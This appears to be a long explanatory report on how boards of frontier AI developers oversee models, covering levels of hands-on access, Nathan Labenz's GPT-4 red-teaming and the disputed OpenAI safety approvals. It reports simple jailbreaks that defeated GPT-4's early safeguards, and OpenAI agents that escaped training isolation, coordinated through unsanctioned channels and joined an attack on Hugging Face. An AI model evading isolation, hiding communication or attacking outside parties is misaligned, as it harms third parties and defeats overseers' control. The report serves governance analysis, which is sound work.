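# Giving boards access to frontier models: why oversight bodies often lack hands-on evaluation and how to provide it

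## What boards of AI developers decide and what they are shown

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. A board of directors or a committee of that board oversees the people who run each company, and at Anthropic a trust does too. Some of these oversight bodies can stop a model's release or dismiss the chief executive. Their members learn about the model mostly from documents and presentations that the company's own staff prepare. Few directors appear to do hands-on testing, in which they give the model their own tasks and questions.

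### Board and management

Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to the chief executive, hires the researchers, chooses what to train and ships the products. The board of directors supervises management. It sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives, but many directors work part-time and depend on information from the management they supervise (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*, 2023).

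A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, which has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety. But the two boards overlap heavily. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, found in September 2026 that every nonprofit director except the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. Anthropic instead has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees appoint a majority of the company's directors and have no financial interest in it.

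The decision that matters most to outsiders is whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, first reviews the evidence and recommends a course, though leadership may also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports. A release does not require a board vote, but the board may reverse the decision.

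Those rules date from April 2025. When OpenAI restructured later that year, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the SSC could require safety measures, including halting a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but could not establish when or why the committee acted.

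Boards can also consider safety policy. In 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security processes and took its recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*.

A board's most direct power is to dismiss the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the best-known use of this power, when OpenAI's board voted on November 17, 2023, to remove Sam Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with the directors. Within days, Altman was back and the board that had voted to remove him was being replaced. The power to dismiss a chief executive can therefore be much weaker in practice than on paper.

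### A model's path to release

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Developers usually train the model first on a large body of text and then with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. At some stage they also train it to decline harmful requests. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and staff can run and test each one as a separate model.

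OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

During research, the company trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet because it does not yet trust the model's good behaviour to prevent harm. The isolation has sometimes failed. On September 20, 2026, an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) found a gap in the training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the activity within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

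Internal deployment comes next, when employees start using the model in their ordinary work. The model is now outside the isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk.

OpenAI chooses a release candidate, the version of a model it proposes to release to the public. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the results of automated evaluations go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. For its most capable models, OpenAI also arranges outside testing and publishes the results in a system card.

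A board normally hears of a model near the end of this path, when there is a release candidate and an accompanying recommendation. Kolter's testimony fits this, since he spoke of data the committee wanted before its "final review". The November document gives the SSC oversight of decisions at every stage, but 日本時事新聞's account doesn't specify what the committee receives during research and internal deployment, or when. This matters in practice because OpenAI's agents had begun to escape their confinement by May 2026, two months before the company disclosed a serious breach, and Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC.

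A model may have been in use inside the company for a long time before the board hears about it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), frontier developers sometimes use their systems internally long before public release, and may have commercial reasons never to release future ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that how a company uses its models internally determines which products exist later, and how soon. Practices vary widely among developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said before, another said after, and a third said that only the tests for certain dangerous behaviours came first. One respondent had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

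A board that waits for the release candidate of one of the most dangerous models will miss the most important decision, which is how to safeguard the model during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires such safeguards for models in its top capability tier, Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI placed both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, in that tier for cybersecurity in November 2026.

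Boards may soon find it easier to get safety documents from earlier in a model's development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI follows this rule itself, its directors will be able to ask for that documentation well before there is anything to release.

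### Five levels of access

What an overseer can see of a model falls into five levels.

1. Reports. The director reads what others have found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a full-sized public specimen. It has chapters on internal deployment, on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and on deception of users, as well as results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The chapter on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning runs to more than 25 pages. A director who reads all of it learns a lot, but somebody else chose every test in it.

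2. Demonstrations. The director watches someone else use the model. An engineer might share a screen at a board meeting and have the model build a working website from a one-line request. The directors see it succeed. They do not see the rehearsals, and nobody in the room has asked for anything the presenter did not expect.

3. Use of the version about to be released. The director has a login to the release candidate and types what she likes. If she once ran a hospital, she might describe the same patient in ten different ways and check whether the advice on dosage stays the same.

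4. Use of versions still in development. The director can run checkpoints from before the release candidate. Outsiders have had access of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company gave more than 100 external red teamers, people whose job is to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, several months with GPT-4o before its launch. They could use snapshots from different stages of training and of safety work. A director on the same terms could put one request to an early snapshot and a late one and compare the answers.

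5. Records of how models behave inside the company. These include monitoring alerts, incident reports and logs of what agents did on internal systems. Some of OpenAI's agents offer a vivid example from 2026. They were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but from May 12 they passed notes on an improvised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through unsanctioned channels, by Not For Private Gain's account, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in May without grasping what it meant. A director with access to the logs could have read the messages, whereas one with only a login to a model would probably never have come across them.

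A board can have one level of access without having those numbered below it. A committee could study incident logs every month even if none of its members had ever used the model, and a director could use a release candidate every evening without being told what earlier models did on the company's servers. The statement "the board had access" is therefore nearly uninformative unless it specifies the level.

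### Why the version matters

Suppose a director with access to the release candidate asks it how to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, and the model refuses. She has learned something about its safeguards but almost nothing about whether it could have answered, because a model that lacks the information can give the same response as one trained to withhold it. Before its refusal training, the same model might have given her a detailed protocol.

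OpenAI says that when its testers measure dangerous capabilities, they use a different version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may mean building a separate variant. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they run it at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The company still treats the result as a lower bound. It had earlier judged its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it dropped that method as flawed in 2025.

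Developers call a version of a model without refusal training "helpful-only". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two companies reported that they restrict such models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and then only for a limited time. A director who asks for one is therefore requesting access that most employees cannot get. Testing a helpful-only model reveals what the model can do but very little about what customers will encounter, so someone has to try the customer version as well to judge both.

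Models also change late in the process. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what both models refuse after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had weakened. Anyone who tried the models before that change used a slightly different version from the one released.

How a model is set up can matter as much as how it was trained. OpenAI sometimes runs models in far larger configurations during research than it offers to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company once put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A director using a single chat window sees the same technology on a much smaller scale.

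### Why boards mostly read and watch

The ordinary reasons why boards stay at reports and demonstrations are not sinister.

Directors work part-time and have other jobs, often demanding ones. Testing a model seriously takes days, and board schedules don't leave time for it.

Boards also have little technical staff of their own. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the public benefit corporation, though it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

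Management controls the board's agenda and much of the information behind it. As Caputo pointed out, OpenAI's chief executive decides who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, and the board relies on that group's work to know when to overrule the chief executive.

Secrecy is another obstacle. An unreleased model is a trade secret and a target for thieves, so companies give access only to people who need it for their jobs, and few people have thought of testing models as part of a director's job.

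New models can also come out faster than a board meets. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A board that meets quarterly would have held at most one regular meeting between the first and last of those dates.

Directors in all kinds of companies rely on written reports, and company law generally lets them. OpenAI's 2025 framework takes the same approach. Staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group reads them, and the SSC may ask for "reports and information". The passage setting out the committee's powers doesn't mention trying the model.

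## GPT-4 in 2022: a director who had not used the model

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, in March 2023. More than four months earlier, Nathan Labenz, a customer who had been testing the model full-time, spoke to a member of OpenAI's board and learned that she had never used it. Labenz led AI research at Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements. He told the story publicly in a November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and gave a longer version on his own podcast. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which has a podcast about careers and global problems, rebroadcast the longer version in December 2023 with a new interview.

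### From customer to red teamer

Waymark paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support plan, and OpenAI's staff had come to value its feedback. In late August 2022 they emailed Waymark access to a new, code-named model and encouraged the company to experiment. Labenz tested the model through the night, and within hours he was using it instead of a search engine.

Labenz described his method in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded two weeks after GPT-4's release. He replayed his real consultations with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, and compared the model's advice with theirs. In one session he described a lump that a dentist had stuck behind one of Labenz's teeth years before. The model suggested what it might be and recommended almost exactly what a later dentist had done about it.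 Labenz knew little about dentistry or law, but he knew how each consultation had ended, so he could tell whether the model's answers were made up.

OpenAI's staff interviewed Labenz about the preview and asked whether the model might be useful for knowledge work. He already preferred it to seeing a doctor, and he thought the staff did not understand what they had built. He asked to join a safety review, and they added him to the red team.

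By Labenz's count, the red team had about 30 members. Only half took an active part, most had little skill at writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. One tester reported that the model was no better than GPT-3, and Labenz attributed this to poor prompting. Labenz dropped his other work and tested the model for 80 hours a week over two months. For a while he wrote half the posts in the group's channel.

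Other descriptions of the testing give different numbers. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that 50 academics and experts tested the model over six months. Freedman, in *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, recalled a secret programme of perhaps five to ten researchers, who had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed. These may be different groups, or counts from different dates. Like Labenz, red team member Aviv Ovadya found the work thin, and he argued for more robust testing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023).

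### A model that refused nothing

The version Labenz first received did whatever he asked, even when he asked for help with violence. OpenAI did not tell the testers how it had trained the model. Labenz believes the company had used human ratings to reward helpful answers and had not yet trained the model to refuse anything. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later supported this part of his story with examples from the same version, under the name "GPT-4-early".

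The staff assured Labenz that the company would not release the model in that form. Late in the project, they gave the testers a version with "-safety" in its name and told them to expect refusals in every unsafe category. The model refused the most obvious harmful question when Labenz asked it plainly, but answered when he used one of the simplest prompting tricks. According to the 80,000 Hours recording, every similar trick he tried also worked, and finding them took minutes. The staff asked whether he was sure he had the new version and said they could not reproduce the problem, and he replied that he had plenty of screenshots.

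Labenz still supported releasing GPT-4. He thought it too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, but feared its successor might be strong enough to cause one. He asked the staff whether they had set conditions for the release, and what they would do if they could not control a more powerful model. They politely said they had a plan but would not tell him what it was. He warned them that he felt a duty to tell someone more senior. As he remembers it, they neither encouraged nor forbade this.

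### The conversation with the director

Labenz consulted friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours of GPT-4. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board and introduced him to a director, whom he has never named. The two spoke around late October 2022, at the end of his two months of testing.

Labenz had expected to compare notes with the director. She told him she had seen a demonstration and heard the model was good, but had not used it. In the recording, he recalls her saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." The director, who had the authority to help dismiss the chief executive, was at level 2 (demonstrations) on the five-level scale. Labenz, a customer, was at level 4 because he had used three or four versions of the model while OpenAI was still working on them.

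Labenz urged her to try the model herself rather than take his word for it. He also asked her to look into whether OpenAI's ability to control its models was keeping up with their power. She thanked him and promised to do so.

Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team invited Labenz to a video call and removed him from the programme for talking to people outside the company. Another tester had told them about his plans. Labenz wrote that when the director made inquiries, OpenAI's team told her not to trust him. She sent him a note thanking him for his feedback and saying that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally. She also reassured him that she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

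OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing Labenz, because he had described GPT-4's abilities to several outsiders while the model was secret. But his discretion had nothing to do with whether the safety version worked, which the director could have checked herself in minutes. Instead, she asked the team whose work he had criticised, and the team's answer was about him. Labenz does not know what she did next, and nobody else has publicly said whether she later tried the model.

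### Refused, not offered or not requested

A director may have no hands-on access because management refuses it, because management never offers it, or because she never asks. A legal right to use the models would deal with a refusal. If management never offers access, the company can routinely give every director a login to each new model. If directors don't think of testing as part of their job, neither measure helps much, and the board has to set aside time for testing and expect them to do it.

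Nothing in Labenz's account suggests that OpenAI refused the director access. She believed she could get it on request. She may have been right, but she had not tested that belief, so her confidence is weak evidence of what management would have done.

Labenz's account better supports the idea that management never offered the director access. He is "very confident" that she would have used the model if OpenAI had made clear to her how much it mattered, though his account doesn't rule out that somebody had mentioned she could try it. He thought of their conversation a year later, when the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid. But he was guessing at the connection, and 80,000 Hours noted that reporters who had investigated the dismissal did not think safety was the cause.

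Later testimony suggests that OpenAI's management told the board little. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She added that this led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board with oversight. The quoted remark was not about access to GPT-4.

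The evidence that the director never requested access is more direct, since it comes from what Labenz says she told him. "I blame everyone here," he wrote, adding that a director who didn't bother to try GPT-4 had herself to blame. In her defence, OpenAI's own staff did not yet know how important the model was. One of them told Labenz that the company had been excited about earlier models that then made less of an impression than it expected. The release was also months away, so she may have thought she had plenty of time. However, Labenz had no inside information and needed only a few hours with the model to see that it was different.

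At least one other person from the board had used GPT-4 extensively. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, told Fortune (2023) that he got access in July, apparently July 2022, a month before Labenz. He then wrote a book with the model's help, according to Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023), which describes him as a former OpenAI director. Hoffman knew many people in the industry and may not have owed his access to his board seat. Still, his case makes it harder to believe that OpenAI had a general policy of keeping the model from directors. Access more likely depended on who asked and whom they knew.

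### How strong the evidence is

Everything known about the conversation comes from Labenz. He recorded his podcast on November 21, 2023, about a year after the events and four days after Altman's dismissal, when people were looking for an explanation for the dismissal. He said the director's words felt tattooed on his brain, but that he had recalled them so often that the memory might be slightly corrupted. He paraphrased most of her note and quoted only one word exactly.

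His story had also changed. In March 2023, he told The Cognitive Revolution that the red team programme eventually "wound down". In November, he said that OpenAI had thrown him out. He explained that he had left this out earlier because the moment had never seemed right and telling it would have felt like an attack on OpenAI. That is believable, but the earlier interview can't independently support what he said about the director.

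Labenz does not seem to hold a grudge against OpenAI, and much of his essay praises the company. He told 80,000 Hours that it had been doing far more safety work than he could see from the red team, and that what he had thought might be negligence was in fact a serious effort. His two November accounts match on the demonstration, the director's confidence about access and the word "indiscretions", but he gave both within a few days, so the match shows only that he was consistent.

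Neither OpenAI nor any former director appears to have answered Labenz publicly. Their silence is hard to interpret. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an April 2025 interview, Toner said that she, unlike former employees, still has a duty to keep board conversations confidential. A director who remembered the events differently might therefore feel unable to say so. OpenAI's statements about the period are compatible with Labenz's account. When it launched GPT-4, its researchers described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, according to Fortune (2023). The safety version could have been as weak in October as Labenz says and much better by March.

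His description of the early model is therefore well supported, and his description of the director is plausible but uncorroborated.

### What an afternoon with both versions could have shown

If the director had asked for a login in October 2022 and received both the early version and the safety version, she could have begun as Labenz did, with a problem from her own work whose answer she already knew. An hour of this would have shown her roughly how capable the model was. She could then have asked each version for things it ought to refuse. The early version would have complied, while the safety version would have refused at first and then complied once she reworded the request in a way any experienced user could have taught her.

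Comparing the two versions revealed that OpenAI was far from finished with training the model to refuse, which a demonstration of either version could easily have hidden. The director would also have found that the staff were wrong about what the safety version would refuse. If they told her they couldn't reproduce the failure, she could have shown it to them and asked how they were testing. She could also have asked which conditions the model had to meet before release. The staff had declined to tell Labenz, but declining to tell a director would have been much harder.

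The director would have needed some help using the model. Most of the red team got poor results because they did not know how to prompt it, and working alone she might have concluded, as one of them did, that it was no improvement on GPT-3. An hour with a good tester beforehand would have reduced that risk, and Labenz would surely have been glad to help.

A single afternoon might also have left her too pessimistic. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, with a less capable model, Labenz ran his old prompts on it and found much stronger safeguards than in the safety version. To see such progress, a director has to save her prompts and repeat them on each new version. Labenz did this for a year with a scenario in which the model plays a fraudster. Every version of GPT-4 complied until GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, refused the most blatant wording, though it still accepted a subtler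 one. Labenz suggested that whoever ran OpenAI next try the scenario by hand on every release.

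## ChatGPT and the disputed safety approvals, 2022–2023

In the year after Labenz spoke to the director, members of OpenAI's board repeatedly learned of the company's releases late, or from someone other than Sam Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both voted to dismiss him in November 2023, have since described these episodes in interviews, in print and under oath. Most of the information they say they lacked was about the company's conduct, such as what it had launched and whether a safety panel had approved it, and access to the model would not have provided it.

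### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told a podcast in 2024 (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She said the same in her deposition for *Musk v. Altman*. Robertson and colleagues, who covered the trial live, reported that Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, and her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition, but she and Toner agree on this point. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis.

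"The board" here must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because the other three directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were executives of the company that built ChatGPT.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned in 2023, answered the former directors in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had already been available for more than eight months. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI secretly released a dangerous new model, but it doesn't address Toner's complaint that nobody had told her about the release.

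Any director could have done some hands-on testing, because GPT-3.5 was open to OpenAI's customers for most of 2022. A few evenings with it would have shown her roughly how well it wrote and how often it made things up. The launch mattered because OpenAI offered the model free to everyone in a chat window, and testing would not have revealed that plan. To learn of it, she needed a list of planned launches, which a manager could have sent in a few minutes. If Toner is right, the outside directors had none of the five levels of access to ChatGPT before its public release. It is unclear whether any of them had used GPT-3.5.

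### Three features of GPT-4

OpenAI had a formal check for GPT-4, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. According to a policy paper Microsoft wrote for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Their staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the DSB reviewed those documents. But according to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

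In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. The newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the relevant excerpt.

The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026 with an article on Altman, which its two reporters discussed on a podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to the article, Altman gave the assurance in December 2022, and Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved some of the features. The two accounts are consistent, but they may rely on the same few people. Altman may also have misunderstood what the panel had decided, but Toner's request would have caught an honest mistake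 as well as a lie.

If she had instead spent a week using GPT-4 with all three features switched on, she might have formed a view of how risky they were and which approvals to ask about first. But she could not have found out by prompting the model whether a committee had approved them. If the features had behaved well, she might even have found Altman's assurance easier to believe. She caught the error with level 1 access (reports), and only because she asked for the underlying paperwork when she already had the chief executive's word. It is unclear whether she had also used GPT-4 by then.

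### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. According to Windows Central's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the test used the then-unreleased GPT-4 without the joint panel's approval. An independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, citing the New Yorker, identified the director as McCauley.

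For a long time, Microsoft's statements suggested that it had not tested GPT-4 in India. In 2023 the company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, "based on earlier models". In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged in a New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it, which was a fair reading at the time. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

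Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same account in court in May 2026. She testified that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing in India before the DSB reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the release itself posed a huge risk. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that the chatbot's strange conversations entered the training data of later models and may have affected all of them permanently. The most famous of those conversations date from Bing's wider release in February 2023, so they are weak evidence about the harm done by the Indian test.

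What Altman knew is less clear. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. If Altman did not yet know, his silence at the meeting was innocent, though at least one employee knew enough to tell McCauley about the test afterwards. The panel's status is also a little uncertain. Shaw said a "predecessor" of the DSB had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023, while Microsoft's policy paper dated the DSB's procedures to 2021 and gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through them.

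A director might have learned more from using the model in this episode than in any other. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had received hostile replies from Bing's chatbot months before Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. If that early chatbot ran on GPT-4, some Bing users in India were unknowingly trying the model at about the time a member of OpenAI's board told Labenz that she had not tried it.

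However, a director would have needed Microsoft's version to see what the Indian user saw. Microsoft gave its chatbot its own instructions and connected it to a search engine, so GPT-4 on OpenAI's own systems could have behaved quite differently. She would probably also have needed to talk to the chatbot at length. Microsoft later limited the number of exchanges in a session to reduce what it called "conversational drift", which suggests that short conversations were less likely to go wrong.

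None of this would have revealed that Microsoft had skipped the review, and a director could not have asked to try a test she had never heard of. Comparing a list of every place where GPT-4 was running with the DSB's approvals would have exposed the gap at once. User complaints would also have helped. Kokotajlo said he was told that the DSB discovered the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop the wider release. A director with those reports would have had something close to level 5 access (records of how models behave), although the records came from a partner's product. As far as anyone has said, McCauley had no access to the Indian test until the employee spoke to her.

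### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB, and that this was incorrect. Hagey had told the same story earlier and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In her version, as Mowshowitz summarised it, the company's head lawyer denied having said this.

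Some coverage of the trial confuses the GPT-4 Turbo dispute with the Indian test. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman had misstated the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo before the model's "launch in India". But the Indian test took place in 2022, about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Campbell said the test used GPT-4 in Bing, and Mowshowitz, working from Hagey's text, listed the two matters separately. Most likely, McCauley or the reporter merged two events. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman did not mention it to the board. In 2023 he gave Murati a false account of the lawyers' advice on GPT-4 Turbo.

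Accounts still conflict on whether the DSB ultimately reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at trial that Altman released it without a safety review, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. TokenFeed, a much weaker source, reported that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and sent the model through the DSB anyway. A lawyer's contention isn't evidence, and TokenFeed's report is too thin to settle the question.

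Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering on assumed facts and had received at least $300,000 for his work on the case. But his point holds, and it also applies to Campbell's view of the Indian test. A company that skips a review when the risk is low may do the same when the risk is high, and its directors will have no warning.

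Hands-on testing would also have been of limited use here. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model already on sale, and Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, thought that skipping the review was "not crazy". A director who tested the model for a week might well have found nothing alarming. She would still not have known what the lawyers had said, which Murati could find out by asking them.

### From private doubts to a dismissal

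The directors learned much of this from documents Altman had not given them. Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, collected dozens of examples of what he regarded as Altman's lies and mistreatment of staff. According to Hagey, screenshots from Murati's Slack messages backed up many of them. McCauley testified that Sutskever had emailed her "dozens of pages" of such material.

Safety was only part of the directors' reason for dismissing Altman. They had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, an arrangement he described as temporary. He had also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of a paper Toner had written. According to Hagey, McCauley had said no such thing, and this was the most egregious of Altman's lies. Hetzner quoted Toner as saying that the directors had put up with such things for years. Altman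 could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation", she said, but eventually the four who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. She rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened them.

The board had shrunk from nine members to six by the time it announced Altman's dismissal on November 17, 2023. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo formed the majority against him. They said almost nothing in public about their reasons, largely to protect Murati as a source, and did not explain them even to Murati when they made her interim chief executive. Their silence backfired. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Murati herself came to want Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Campbell also signed the employees' letter, because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which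 she expected to care even less about safety. Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a board seat.

The directors had evidence that persuaded them but could not show it to the people whose support they needed, and more time with the models would not have solved that problem. They needed documents they had obtained themselves, through a channel that did not expose an executive who worked for the man they were investigating.

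The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. The summary does not fully rebut Toner and McCauley, whose main complaint was that they couldn't trust Altman. A chief executive can lose a board's trust by misstating a safety approval even when the product is harmless.

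In the May 2024 Economist article that Taylor and Summers answered, the two former directors concluded more broadly that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

### What the trial settled

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing the two men of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich its insiders. His lawyers used the former directors' evidence to attack Altman's honesty. When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

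The witnesses testified under oath, which makes their evidence more valuable than an interview or an anonymous quotation. But they were describing events from more than two years earlier, and Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. Piedmont Exedra described McCauley as nervous and at times halting in the deposition segments shown to the jury. OpenAI's lawyers responded to Campbell's criticism by getting her to agree that the company's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

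The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that Musk lost. The verdict cleared the defendants of liability on his two civil claims, which concerned the charity and the money people had made from it. It did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors about ChatGPT, the three features, the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo. A jury could have believed all of Toner's and McCauley's testimony and still found against Musk.

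Of the four episodes, the Indian test has the strongest evidence, because Microsoft eventually confirmed what it had denied. Murati's sworn testimony supports the story about the lawyers, and two former directors have testified that nobody told them about ChatGPT. The claim about the three GPT-4 features relies on what insiders told reporters. The DSB's approval records would show whether it is true, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published them.

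## Blue Bell, Boeing and what directors may demand to see

Toner and McCauley complained that they learned late, or by accident, about launches and skipped reviews. Delaware's courts have dealt with similar complaints about other companies for thirty years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company are all Delaware corporations, so the rules from those cases apply to their directors. Two of the most important recent cases involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer.

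### The duty to set up reporting and heed it

The main rule takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company whose stockholders sued its directors in 1994, after prosecutors charged the company over illegal payments to doctors. Caremark later pleaded guilty and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. He also called the stockholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, a line quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026).

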